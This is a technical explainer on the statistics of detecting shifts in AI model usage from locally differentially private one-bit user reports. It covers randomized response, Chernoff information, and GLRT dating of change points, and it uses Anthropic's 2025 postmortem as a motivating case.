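# Detecting shifts in AI model usage from privacy-protected user reports: what local differential privacy costs

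## The monitoring problem and its basic terms

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with finding when the process behind a sequence of observations changed. It grew out of quality control and is now also commonly used in public health and finance. A company that runs an AI model has a similar problem when it wants to know whether some kind of misuse or odd model behaviour has suddenly become more common. The evidence is in its users' conversations, which are private. Local differential privacy addresses this by having each user's device add random noise to a short report before sending it, so the company runs its statistics only on the noisy reports.

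The simplest monitor of this kind uses single bits. A small program on each device checks every finished conversation for one thing, such as a request for help with a phishing email, and the device sends a 1 if the program flagged the conversation and a 0 if it did not. In an example without noise, about 10% of the bits are 1s for months. Then a trick for getting around the model's safeguards spreads on a forum, or an update changes how the model responds, and the share rises to 40% and stays there. The time of this rise is called the change point. The provider wants to determine from the sequence of bits whether the share rose and, if so, when.

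A signal this common that jumps this far is an easy case, but it keeps the arithmetic simple and resembles the cases statisticians tend to simulate. The main experiments in *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (Yadav, Cadir and colleagues, 2026) use a count whose underlying rate rises from 1 to 4.

### Dating a past change and catching a new one

"Whether" and "when" sound like one question, but statisticians treat them as two tasks, each with its own measure of success.

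In the offline task, the analyst has a stored batch of reports, such as last month's, and estimates where in the batch the change happened. The work isn't urgent, and the analyst can use reports from both before and after the change. Yadav and colleagues study this version. They assume that the reports are independent, that the batch contains exactly one change, and that the analyst already knows both distributions (here, 10% ones before the change and 40% after). An estimate counts as correct if it misses the true change point by at most α reports, and the failure probability is the chance of a larger miss. At 100,000 reports a day, α = 500 means dating the change to within about seven minutes.

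In the online task, reports arrive one by one, and after each one the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for more. Waiting longer makes a false alarm less likely but a late alarm more likely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection with Local Differential Privacy*, treat these two errors separately, as is standard. They set a minimum for the average run length, which is the average number of reports between false alarms when nothing has changed, and then look for the procedure with the smallest detection delay, which is the number of reports between the change and the alarm. Berrett and Yu (2021), in *Locally private online change point detection*, the first paper on change points under local privacy, use a stricter rule that caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

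The acceptable run length also depends on traffic. If a provider receives 100,000 reports a day, an average of 10,000 reports between false alarms means about ten false alarms daily. To get one every ten days, the provider needs an average run length of a million reports.

A provider will often want to do both tasks, one after the other. The alarm goes off some time after the change, so the time of the alarm doesn't reliably identify the cause. Someone then has to use the stored reports to date the change and see which software release or outside event it coincides with.

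### A fault that privacy controls made harder to diagnose

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes a month in which three bugs caused its Claude models to give some users bad answers. The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. Two more followed on August 25 and 26. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the misrouting much worse, and it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. Engineers deployed a routing fix on September 4.

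Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its privacy and security controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the faulty exchanges they needed in order to identify or reproduce the bugs.

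Anthropic names privacy as only one of several causes of the delay and gives more weight to its reliance on noisy evaluations, which had failed to detect the problem. In a similar episode in spring 2026, three product changes made the company's coding tool worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes early complaints that were hard to distinguish from normal variation, but it does not mention privacy as a cause. User feedback is noisy enough that shifts in it are hard to detect even without noise added to protect privacy.

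Still, a one-bit monitor might have helped in the 2025 case. When negative reports spiked on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Collecting one bit per conversation, recording whether the user was dissatisfied, might have dated the jump closely enough for engineers to suspect that change first. They would still have had to find the bug by other means, because the bits would not have included any of the broken answers. The case is also messier than the textbook one, because there was a small rise on August 5 and a much bigger one more than three weeks later, and the fault at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

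### Central and local differential privacy

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants that have appeared since. For a monitor, the most important distinction is where the noise is added.

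In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted party collects everyone's raw data, computes a result and adds noise to it before release. The guarantee is that if two datasets differ only by one extra record, any given output is at most e^ε times as likely under one as under the other, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy level that the designer picks. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data. If the monitor worked this way, the provider would hold every true bit and would add noise only to, say, the daily count that it passes to its analysts. That would protect users against anyone who sees the count, but not against the provider or an intruder who copies the provider's server.

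The local form removes the need for a trusted party, because each device randomizes its own report. A randomizing procedure M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every two possible true values x and x′ and every possible report y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y].

For one-bit reports, local differential privacy requires that a device whose true bit is 1 be at most e^ε times as likely to send a 1 as a device whose true bit is 0. The same limit applies to sending a 0, with the roles swapped. Randomized response, which sends the true bit with a fixed probability and the other bit otherwise, is the simplest procedure that meets this condition. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protection holds even if an attacker has taken over the collector, and OpenDP's *The Local Model* adds that it also holds if someone intercepts the report on its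 way. Google, Apple and Microsoft have all used local differential privacy to gather statistics from browsers, phones and PCs.

The parameter ε limits how much a report can change an observer's odds about a user. Suppose an observer thinks a user's conversation is equally likely to have been flagged or not, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the report are the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that report if the true bit is 1 divided by its probability if the true bit is 0. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* explains that differential privacy caps this ratio. At ε = 1 the cap is 2.72, so one report can raise the odds to at most 2.72 to 1, which takes the observer's belief from 50% to 73%.

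Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, work out the corresponding bounds for any starting belief. Their setting is a central one, in which a manager sees a noisy summary of a staff survey: at ε = 0.1, a 50% suspicion about how one employee answered can end up only between about 48% and 52%. The same arithmetic holds for a single local report. If p is the belief beforehand, the belief afterwards is at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε), which gives these ceilings:

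| Belief before the report that the true bit is 1 | Highest belief after it, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 69% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 95% |

Another of their results limits how many percentage points one report can shift a belief, whatever the starting belief. At ε = 1, the limit is about 24 points. So if a user's device sends a 1 under a monitor for a rare kind of misuse, the user is still very probably innocent, judging by that report alone.

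Two limits on the guarantee matter here. First, it covers only the worst case. Gonze and colleagues show that two procedures with the same ε can leak quite different amounts to an attacker who tries to reconstruct people's true values. Second, it does not hide facts about the population. If the monitor reveals that 40% of conversations now get a flag, everyone becomes somewhat more suspicious of every user, including users who never sent a report. No privacy scheme could prevent this without making the monitor useless, because that percentage is what the provider set out to learn.

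Karmitsa and colleagues explain that later calculations on the noisy data cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as they don't use the raw data again. A provider can therefore use the same stored reports to run a live alarm and to estimate afterward when a shift happened, with no further loss of privacy.

### Measuring how far apart "before" and "after" are

How quickly anyone can detect a change depends on how much the reports differ before and after it. Four quantities measure this difference. The values here are for the jump from 10% to 40% in the true bits, without noise, and use natural logarithms.

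The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in a single report. It is the probability of the report under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. A 1 has a ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4, so it is four times as likely after the change as before. A 0 has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so it is weak evidence against a change. For independent reports the ratios multiply, so three 1s and two 0s give a combined ratio of about 28. Statisticians usually add logarithms instead, so each 1 adds 1.39 to the score and each 0 subtracts 0.41. Both detection methods in this field, the generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT) for stored batches and CUSUM for live streams, add up these scores.

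This is the same kind of ratio that the privacy guarantee caps, but it compares different alternatives. The observer in the privacy definition compares two possible values of one user's bit, while the monitor compares two possible states of the whole population. Noise that weakens the evidence about each user also weakens the evidence about the population, which is why privacy makes shifts in usage harder to detect.

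Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For a single bit, it is the difference between the two rates, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. An analyst who initially considers "before" and "after" equally likely, sees one bit, and guesses "after" for a 1 and "before" for a 0 will be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This 15-point gain is half the total variation distance, and no other guessing rule does better.

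The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average score per report once the change has happened:

0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31.

The KL divergence determines how long a live alarm takes to detect a change. After the change, the running score rises by an average of 0.31 per report, and the alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. Zhang and colleagues give the standard result that, for long run lengths, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the average run length divided by the KL divergence. A provider that accepts one false alarm per million reports would therefore wait for about 44 reports (13.8/0.31). Before the change, each report adds about −0.23 on average, which keeps the running score low. The two averages differ in size because KL divergence changes when "old" and "new" are swapped.

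Dating a change calls for a measure that treats the two sides alike, because the estimate can be too early as easily as too late. Chernoff information does this. Its formula takes a weighted geometric mean of the two probabilities for each possible report, adds these up, and picks the weight λ between 0 and 1 that makes the sum smallest:

Chernoff information = −log of the minimum over λ of [0.1^λ · 0.4^(1−λ) + 0.9^λ · 0.6^(1−λ)].

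The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. If they are identical, the sum is 1 and the Chernoff information is 0. Here the sum reaches its minimum of about 0.934 at λ ≈ 0.46, so the Chernoff information is about 0.068. The Chernoff information determines how fast the probability of a wrong date falls as the tolerance widens. Yadav and colleagues prove a bound on this probability for the GLRT. Widening the tolerance by one report multiplies the bound by roughly e^−0.068, so widening it by ten reports cuts the bound about in half.

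### The order in which a builder decides

The first step is to define what makes a device send a 1 and to estimate the base rate, which is the share of reports that are truly positive in ordinary times. The four quantities above all depend on this rate and on the size of the jump, so a builder who does not know the rate cannot predict how well any monitor will perform.

The designer must then decide whom the users need protection from. NIST, the US standards institute, treats this choice of threat model as a basic part of the design, and notes that most research on differential privacy assumes the central form. A provider can use that form if its users trust it with their raw bits. If they do not, or if the provider would prefer not to hold data that an intruder could steal, the users' devices must add the noise, or the design must spread the trust over several parties.

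The builder then sets ε and the unit of privacy, which determines whether the guarantee covers one report, everything a user sends in a day, or everything that user ever sends. Privacy losses add up across reports about the same person, so five reports at ε = 1 each amount in the worst case to ε = 5, which allows a likelihood ratio of 148. On choosing ε, Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist who helped write its 2025 guidelines on differential privacy, said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness," and added that the question comes up again with every use.

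Once ε is fixed, the builder chooses the randomizing procedure and then the statistical target. For dating a shift, the target is a tolerance and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. For a live alarm, it is an average run length and an acceptable delay. The builder also has to choose the smallest rise worth detecting, since it determines how many reports the monitor needs. If the product does not generate that many in the time available, the builder has to accept a larger ε, a slower alarm or a less precise date, or add the noise somewhere other than on the device. Finally, the builder has to check the assumptions behind these calculations against real traffic, in which one user may send forty reports in an afternoon and another may switch reporting off.

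## Adding noise to each report before it is sent

Randomized response is about forty years older than differential privacy and was invented for survey questions that people would rather not answer. Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed giving each respondent a spinner that points to group A with a known probability, say three quarters, and to group B the rest of the time. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. Members of either group can answer "yes", so the interviewer learns little about any one person. But because the interviewer knows how often the spinner points each way, they can estimate the share of A in the population from the total number of yeses. Warner noted that a simpler rule is statistically equivalent, and monitoring software uses this version, in which the respondent makes a true statement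 with probability three quarters and a false one otherwise.

The method needs more respondents than a direct survey. In Warner's example of an evenly split population, a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 400 people with the three-quarters spinner, against about 100 if everyone answers a direct question truthfully. Warner argued that people often don't. Suppose 60% of the population belongs to A and a tenth of the B members claim to be in A. A direct survey then overstates A by 4 points, however many people it asks. With 1,000 respondents, a spinner set to 80% cuts the mean squared error to 37% of the direct survey's, although one set to 60% makes it 3.4 times as large. Lying isn't a problem when software on a device sends the reports, so a monitor gets the added noise without this benefit, unless the privacy guarantee persuades more users to leave reporting switched on.

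### Randomizing a single bit

Under ε-local differential privacy, a device may be at most e^ε times as likely to send its true bit as the opposite one. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the least noisy setting that meets the requirement is

probability of flipping the bit = 1/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1 the device flips 27% of its bits. Warner's three-quarters spinner flips 25%, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1.

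Now let p be the true share of 1s and q the share of 1s that the provider receives. A received 1 is either a true 1 that the device left alone or a true 0 that it flipped. If c stands for 1 minus twice the flip probability, which works out as (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) or tanh(ε/2), adding up the two cases gives

q = (1 − c)/2 + c·p.

The term (1 − c)/2 is the share of 1s that the provider would receive even if every true bit were 0. The factor c is the fraction of any change in p that survives the noise. For the earlier example, in which the true share rises from 10% to 40%, the formula gives:

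| ε | Bits flipped | c | Received share before | Received share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 | 48.0% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.46 | 31.5% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.91 | 13.8% | 40.9% |

At ε = 1, the noise shrinks a 30-point jump to about 14 points. Most of the 1s received before the change are false. Out of 1,000 devices, about 73 of the 100 with a true 1 report a 1, and so do about 242 of the 900 with a true 0. Each report is therefore much weaker evidence of a change. A true 1 is four times as likely after the change as before it, but a received 1 is only 1.44 times as likely.

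To estimate p, the analyst runs the formula backwards: subtract (1 − c)/2 from the observed share of 1s and divide by c. If 3,300 of 10,000 reports at ε = 1 are 1s, the estimate is (0.330 − 0.269)/0.462, or about 13.2%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true share. Dividing by c also magnifies the random error, though. In the notation used here, Warner's formula for the variance with n reports is

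p(1 − p)/n + (1/c² − 1)/(4n).

The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second comes from the noise. With a true share of 10% and 10,000 reports at ε = 1, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.3 without noise.

The noise term does not depend on p, so a rarer signal has less sampling error but the same error from the noise. This is the main reason rare signals are hard to monitor under local privacy. With a true share of 0.1%, 10,000 reports at ε = 1 would give a negative estimate about 46% of the time. Warner thought an estimate outside the range from 0 to 1 was a remote possibility in large samples, which is reasonable for the shares of 50% and 60% in his examples.

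A change detector can skip this conversion and run the likelihood ratio test directly on the received bits, using the two values of q in place of the two values of p.

### Reports with more than two possible values

A provider may also want to know what kind of problem users are having. The program on the device then sorts each conversation into one of r categories. In r-ary randomized response, the natural extension, the device sends the true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + r − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + r − 1). At ε = 1, it sends the true category 73% of the time with two categories, 48% with four and 23% with ten.

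Warner suggested a different extension for estimating a distribution over five income classes, which was to ask each person for five separate randomized answers, one for each class. Under local differential privacy, those answers share a privacy budget. Moving a person from one class to another changes two of the five true answers, so five answers at ε = 1 each give the weaker combined guarantee of ε = 2.

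If P is a category's true share, its share among the received reports is

(1 + (e^ε − 1)·P)/(e^ε + r − 1).

The noise therefore multiplies any change in a category's share by (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + r − 1), which at ε = 1 is 0.46 for two categories, 0.30 for four and 0.15 for ten. So a builder has good reason to use as few categories as possible, and has to decide which ones to merge.

Merging categories loses no evidence of a change if their shares change by the same factor. Suppose four kinds of complaint have shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% before a change and 30%, 40%, 20% and 10% after it. The second and third kinds both double, so a conversation of either kind is the same evidence for a change, and knowing which kind it was adds nothing. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Yadav and colleagues use this in aggregated randomized response, which merges all categories with the same likelihood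 ratio and then applies randomized response to the merged groups. In the example, this leaves three groups, and at ε = 1 the chance of sending the true one rises from 48% to 58%. Shares estimated from real traffic will hardly ever give exactly equal ratios, and when all the ratios differ, the mechanism is just r-ary randomized response.

The binary mechanism merges the categories further, into just two groups, and applies randomized response to the resulting bit. A category belongs to the first group if its share before the change is at least a threshold τ times its share after the change. With τ = 1, the first group holds the categories that become rarer or keep the same share, and the second holds those that become more common. The device then in effect reports, with noise, whether its conversation looks more like the old traffic or the new.

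Finding the best τ is easy because the groups change only when τ passes one of the categories' likelihood ratios. The builder sorts the categories by ratio, tries each way to cut the sorted list in two, and keeps the cut with the highest Chernoff information. The computation grows roughly in proportion to r log r, so the search is practical for thousands of categories.

In one of the paper's test cases, four categories have shares of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 before the change and the same shares in reverse order after it. The ratios of old share to new are 11, 1.67, 0.6 and 0.09, already in order, so there are three possible cuts. At ε = 1, the middle cut, which puts the first two categories in one group, gives a Chernoff information of 0.040, while the other two each give about 0.028. The middle cut corresponds to τ = 1, as expected from the symmetry of the example.

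### Which mechanism suits which ε

All four ratios in this example are different, so aggregated randomized response keeps all four categories. The Chernoff information of the two mechanisms compares as follows:

| ε | Binary mechanism | Aggregated randomized response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.101 |
| 2.5 | 0.150 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.204 | 0.269 |
| No noise | 0.223 | 0.330 |

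At ε = 1, a report from the binary mechanism contains about 1.7 times as much information as one from the other mechanism. The two are equally informative near ε = 2.5, and at ε = 4 the binary mechanism's report contains about three quarters as much.

The binary mechanism leads at small ε because heavy noise makes each possible report almost as likely after the change as before it. The Chernoff information is then nearly proportional to the squares of the differences that remain. Each report is somewhat more likely for certain true categories, and the difference in its probability depends on how far the combined share of those categories moves. Under the binary mechanism, that share moves by 60 points, from 80% to 20% for one report and from 20% to 80% for the other. No other grouping of categories could move further, because each group contains all the categories that move in one direction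 and none that move in the other. Under randomized response, each report favors a single category, and the four shares move by 50, 10, 10 and 50 points. The average square is 0.36 for the binary mechanism and 0.13 for randomized response, so the binary mechanism's advantage approaches a factor of 2.8 as ε approaches 0.

At large ε nearly every report is true, and most of the loss comes from information the mechanism discards before adding noise. The binary mechanism does not distinguish the first category, whose share falls to an eleventh of its old value, from the second, whose share falls by less than half. Even without noise it cannot exceed 0.223, while aggregated randomized response approaches the full 0.330.

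Yadav and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For any two distributions, aggregated randomized response has the highest Chernoff information of all ε-locally private mechanisms when ε is high enough, and a binary mechanism does when ε is low enough. Both thresholds depend on the distributions, so each case still needs its own calculation. The paper also gives a rule of thumb based on its error bounds. With r groups (three or more), the binary mechanism has the better bound whenever (e^ε + 1)² is less than r(e^ε + r − 1). This condition holds for every ε up to 1, and up to about 1.5 for four groups and 2.7 for ten. The rule compares upper bounds on the errors rather than the errors themselves, and it is cautious, since the binary mechanism in the four-category example stays ahead until ε is about 2.5.

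These results build on *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014), which proved similar results for KL divergence and related measures. It showed that for a finite set of categories the best mechanism always has a "staircase" form, in which the probabilities of sending any given report under two different true values are either equal or differ by a factor of exactly e^ε. The binary mechanism and randomized response are both staircases. Solving a linear program finds the best mechanism, but for r categories the program has 2^r variables, which is 16 for four categories and over a million for twenty.

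For larger problems, Kairouz and colleagues recommend computing the KL divergence for both randomized response and the binary mechanism, then using whichever gives the higher value. They tested this on 100 random pairs of distributions over six categories. Randomized response alone sometimes kept only 10% of the optimal divergence when ε was small, and the binary mechanism alone sometimes kept only 25% when ε was large. The better of the two always kept at least 70% with six categories and at least 55% with twelve. At intermediate values of ε, a builder with only a few categories might still benefit from solving the linear program.

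#### A gap in a proof, and why τ = 1 can be the wrong choice

The 2014 theorem on small ε sets the threshold at τ = 1. Yadav and colleagues found that its proof relies on a strict inequality that fails if some category has the same share before and after the change. The choice of group for such a category affects the groups' starting shares but not how far those shares move. Their corrected proof, which covers the measures that determine Chernoff information, shows that one of the two placements is optimal at small ε, but which one varies from case to case.

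The difference is usually small. Suppose three categories go from 40%, 30% and 30% to 10%, 30% and 60%. The threshold τ = 1 groups the unchanged category with the first, so the bit tracks the third category's rise from 30% to 60%. Grouping it with the third instead makes the bit track the first category's fall from 40% to 10%, which gives about 6% more Chernoff information at ε = 1. The sort-and-scan search tries both groupings, so a builder who uses it does not have to think about ties.

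At large ε the choice of τ matters much more. In a five-category example in the same paper, τ = 1 achieves only about half the Chernoff information of the best threshold at ε = 6. The combined share of two categories rises from about 1% to 41%. A third category barely rises, from 40.8% to 41.2%, but τ = 1 still groups it with the other two, so the bit reports membership in a group whose share rises from 42% to 82%. Moving the threshold to exclude the third category leaves a group that almost never occurs before the change, so even one report from it is strong evidence that the change has happened.

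### Why Laplace noise does no better

Many differentially private systems add random numbers from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. A device holding a 0 or 1 could add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to it and send the result, perhaps 2.3 or −0.8. This satisfies ε-local differential privacy, and a report with decimal places may appear to carry more information than a single bit that may have been flipped.

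It carries less. Write g₁(z) and g₀(z) for the probability densities of a Laplace report z when the true bit is 1 and when it is 0. Suppose the device sends a randomized bit instead, and the provider then draws a number from one of two distributions of its own. If the received bit is 1, it uses the density

h₁(z) = (e^ε·g₁(z) − g₀(z))/(e^ε − 1),

and if the received bit is 0, it uses the same formula with g₁ and g₀ swapped. Both formulas are valid densities. They integrate to 1, and they never go negative because the privacy guarantee keeps g₀ and g₁ within a factor of e^ε of each other. Averaging over the device's random flip gives back exactly g₁ when the true bit is 1 and exactly g₀ when it is 0.

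So a provider that receives randomized bits can convert them into Laplace reports without learning anything more about the users. Any test that works on Laplace reports would work equally well on the converted ones, so randomized response can do at least as well at the same ε. The argument relies only on the Laplace distribution's privacy guarantee. Kairouz and colleagues prove more generally that any ε-locally private report about a single bit can be produced from the output of randomized response. *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms* (2025) extends the idea beyond single bits, showing that any privacy mechanism splits into two steps, one of which is a staircase mechanism.

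The reverse conversion fails because some Laplace reports carry less information than a randomized bit. A report above 1 or below 0 favors one value of the true bit by a likelihood ratio of exactly e^ε, the same as a randomized bit. A report between 0 and 1 has a weaker ratio, and a report of 0.5 gives no information about the true bit. At ε = 1, about 32% of reports fall in this range. If the analyst rounds each report to the nearer of 0 and 1, 30% of the bits are wrong, compared with 27% under randomized response. If the analyst instead averages the unrounded reports to estimate a true share of 10%, the variance is about 2.1/n, compared with 1.0/n under randomized response, so the same precision takes about twice as many reports.

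Laplace noise is easier to justify for measurements that can take many values. In their live detector, Zhang and colleagues transform each observation into a number within fixed limits and then add Laplace noise. The noisy reports follow a distribution with an explicit formula, which makes the alarm's score quick to compute. Numerical noise makes little sense for categories, because their order is arbitrary. Kairouz and colleagues tested it by numbering six categories and adding geometric noise, the whole-number counterpart of Laplace noise. On average, both the binary mechanism and randomized response kept considerably more of the KL divergence than geometric noise did at every privacy level they tested.

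### Fixing the question in advance

The calculations so far assume that the builder knows what the change will look like. This assumption matters most for the binary mechanism, because the builder chooses its two groups based on the expected change, and the mechanism cannot detect a change that leaves each group's share the same.

In the four-category example, the first two categories make up 80% of the total before the change. Suppose that instead of the expected reversal, the first category swaps shares with the second and the third with the fourth. The shares become 0.25, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.15. In the true data, this is a bigger shift than the jump from 10% to 40% (Chernoff information of 0.089 versus 0.068). But the first two categories still make up 80%, so the received bits have exactly the same distribution as before, and no statistical test can detect the change from them, however many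 reports arrive.

The provider cannot regroup the old data either, because it received only a noisy bit about which group each category belonged to. If the devices still hold the old conversations, they could answer a second question about them, but that would use up more of the users' privacy budget. Otherwise the provider can ask the new question only about future conversations, and if the change has already happened by then, it may have no answers from before the change to compare with. Under central differential privacy, a provider that held the raw data could try a different grouping on the same records, though this would also use up more of the privacy budget.

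Randomized response on all the original categories gives some protection against unexpected changes. Kairouz and colleagues point out that the mechanism does not depend on the two distributions, so nobody has to predict the change before the devices start sending reports. In the example at ε = 1, the unexpected swap has a Chernoff information of 0.008 under this mechanism instead of zero, but the expected reversal has 0.023 instead of 0.040. Aggregated randomized response loses part of this protection whenever it merges categories, because it can't detect a shift between two categories in the same group.

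A builder can also use more than one grouping. Half of the devices might put categories one and two together, and the other half categories one and three. Each device still sends a single bit at ε = 1. The Chernoff information per report, averaged over the two halves, is 0.029 for the expected reversal and a little under 0.009 for the swap. In this example, both figures are higher than those for four-way randomized response. The two groupings would still miss a shift in which categories one and four each gained as much as two and three each lost, because the group totals would stay the same in both halves.

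The one-bit monitor has the same limitation, even though it involves no choice of τ, because whoever writes the program that flags conversations has already sorted every possible conversation into two groups. With only two values to report, aggregated randomized response and the binary mechanism are identical, and randomized response is optimal at every ε, so the builder's only real decision is what to flag. A monitor that asks a narrow question, such as whether a conversation contains one particular trick for getting around the safeguards, shows a large relative jump if that trick spreads but misses a new one. A monitor that asks a broad question, such as whether the user seemed dissatisfied, can pick up faults that nobody foresaw, but its base rate is higher, so a fault that affects a few users barely changes the share of conversations flagged.

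## Finding when a past change happened

Once the noisy reports are in storage, an analyst can date a change in them with a few lines of code. The standard method is the generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT). In the version that Yadav and colleagues study, it has three steps:

1. Score every report by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.
2. For each candidate change point, add up the scores from that report to the end of the record.
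3. Choose the candidate with the highest total, or the earliest one if there is a tie.

A candidate is a possible first report drawn from the new distribution. A high total means the reports from that point on look more like the new traffic than the old. The program can compute all the totals in one pass by starting at the last report and working backward, adding one score at a time.

### A run of twelve reports

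The scores come from the share of 1s among the received reports, which at ε = 1 rises from 31.5% to 45.4% when the flag rate goes from 10% to 40%. A received 1 therefore scores +0.365 and a received 0 scores −0.226. Without noise, the scores would be +1.386 and −0.405.

In this made-up run of twelve reports, the change comes at report 7, and the noise has flipped bits 5, 8 and 11:

| Report | True bit | Received bit | Total from here on, true bits | Total from here on, received bits |
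|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.71 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.13 | **0.55** |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.54 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | **2.94** | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1.56 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.96 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.68 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.45 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.23 |

The test correctly gives report 7 on the true bits, but on the received bits it gives report 5, two reports too early, because of the false 1 at report 5. The totals for reports 5 and 7 differ only by the scores of reports 5 and 6, since both totals include every score from report 7 onward.

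Because of this cancellation, the accuracy of the date depends on the reports near the change, not on the length of the record. A candidate 500 reports away from the true change point can be chosen only if the reports in between look, on balance, as if they came from the wrong side of the change, and this becomes less likely as the distance grows. An extra month of data adds only distant candidates, which are almost never chosen.

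In *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (2018), Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues gave the first accuracy guarantee for this estimator on a record of finite length. Its error bound does not grow with the length of the record. Earlier theory had mostly studied the estimator's behavior as the record grows without limit.

### How far off the date can be

The October 2026 revision of Yadav and colleagues' paper contains a much tighter guarantee. Wherever in the record the change falls, the probability of missing it by more than α reports is at most

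2x(1 − x/2), where x = exp(−(α + 1) · Chernoff information).

For a jump from 10% to 40% without noise, the Chernoff information is 0.068 and the bound is 72% for a tolerance of 10 reports, 42% for 20, 6% for 50 and 0.2% for 100. The bound falls to 5% at a tolerance of 54 reports, while the 2018 guarantee requires about 670 for the same 5%. Both results cover the same estimator, so the improvement comes entirely from a better proof. The theorem also applies to noisy bits if the Chernoff information is computed from the received shares instead of the true ones.

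The proof compares the true change point with a candidate m reports earlier. The candidate's total score minus the true change point's total score equals the sum of the scores of the m reports in between. These reports come from before the change, so each one lowers the sum by 0.23 on average, and the candidate can be chosen only if chance keeps the sum at zero or above.

Yadav and colleagues turn this sum into a product. In the example, each 1 multiplies the product by 2.11 and each 0 by 0.80, which are the likelihood ratios 4 and 2/3 raised to the power 0.54. Since 10% of these reports are 1s, the average multiplier is 0.934, which is the minimum in the formula for the Chernoff information.

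Dividing the product by 0.934 at every step gives a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. By Doob's maximal inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most 1/h of ever reaching h. If a candidate more than α reports too early has a lead of zero or more, the original product is at least 1 there, so the martingale has reached at least exp((α + 1) · 0.068). The probability that this happens for any such candidate, however distant, is therefore at most x.

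The same argument works for candidates that are too late. The two sides involve different reports, so they are independent, and the probability that at least one fails is at most 1 − (1 − x)² = 2x(1 − x/2).

### The limit for any method

Yadav and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every method. They consider possible change points spaced 2α + 1 reports apart, so that no estimate can be within α of two of them. Only the 2α + 1 reports between two neighboring points help distinguish them, because all other reports have the same distribution whichever of the two is the true change point.

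For a tolerance of 10, this means judging whether 21 bits come from before or after the change. Without noise, the best rule is to answer "after" if at least five are 1s. It is wrong for 5.2% of batches from before the change and 3.7% from after it. A change point in the middle of the row has a neighbor on each side, so both kinds of mistake count toward its error. By this argument, no method can keep its worst-case error below about 8.8% in a record of 2,000 reports.

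The general formula is simpler to compute but weaker. Writing I for the Chernoff information, the worst-case error is at least

(1 − 1/M) · exp(−(2α + 1) · I − ½ · Σ · √(2α + 1)).

M is the number of change points in the row, and Σ measures how much the score of a single report varies (0.75 in the example). As α grows, the square-root term matters less, and the comparison depends mainly on the exponents, which are about 2α · I in the lower bound and α · I in the guarantee. So the error of the best possible method might shrink with an exponent up to twice the one in the guarantee for the GLRT.

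A factor of two in an exponent can make a large difference in probability. At a tolerance of 50, the formula gives a lower bound on the error probability of about 0.002%, while the GLRT's guaranteed error is 6%. The gap in tolerance is smaller. For large α, even the best possible method would need at least about half the GLRT's tolerance to match its guaranteed error.

Part of the gap may come from a real weakness of the test. Suppose the tolerance α is 10 and two candidates 16 reports apart have nearly equal totals. The GLRT picks one of them, and if the other is correct, the answer is off by 16. An analyst who reported the midpoint would be within 8 reports either way. Reporting the midpoint works only for candidates up to 2α apart, so the lower bound needs a spacing of 2α + 1.

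### Whether a change happened at all

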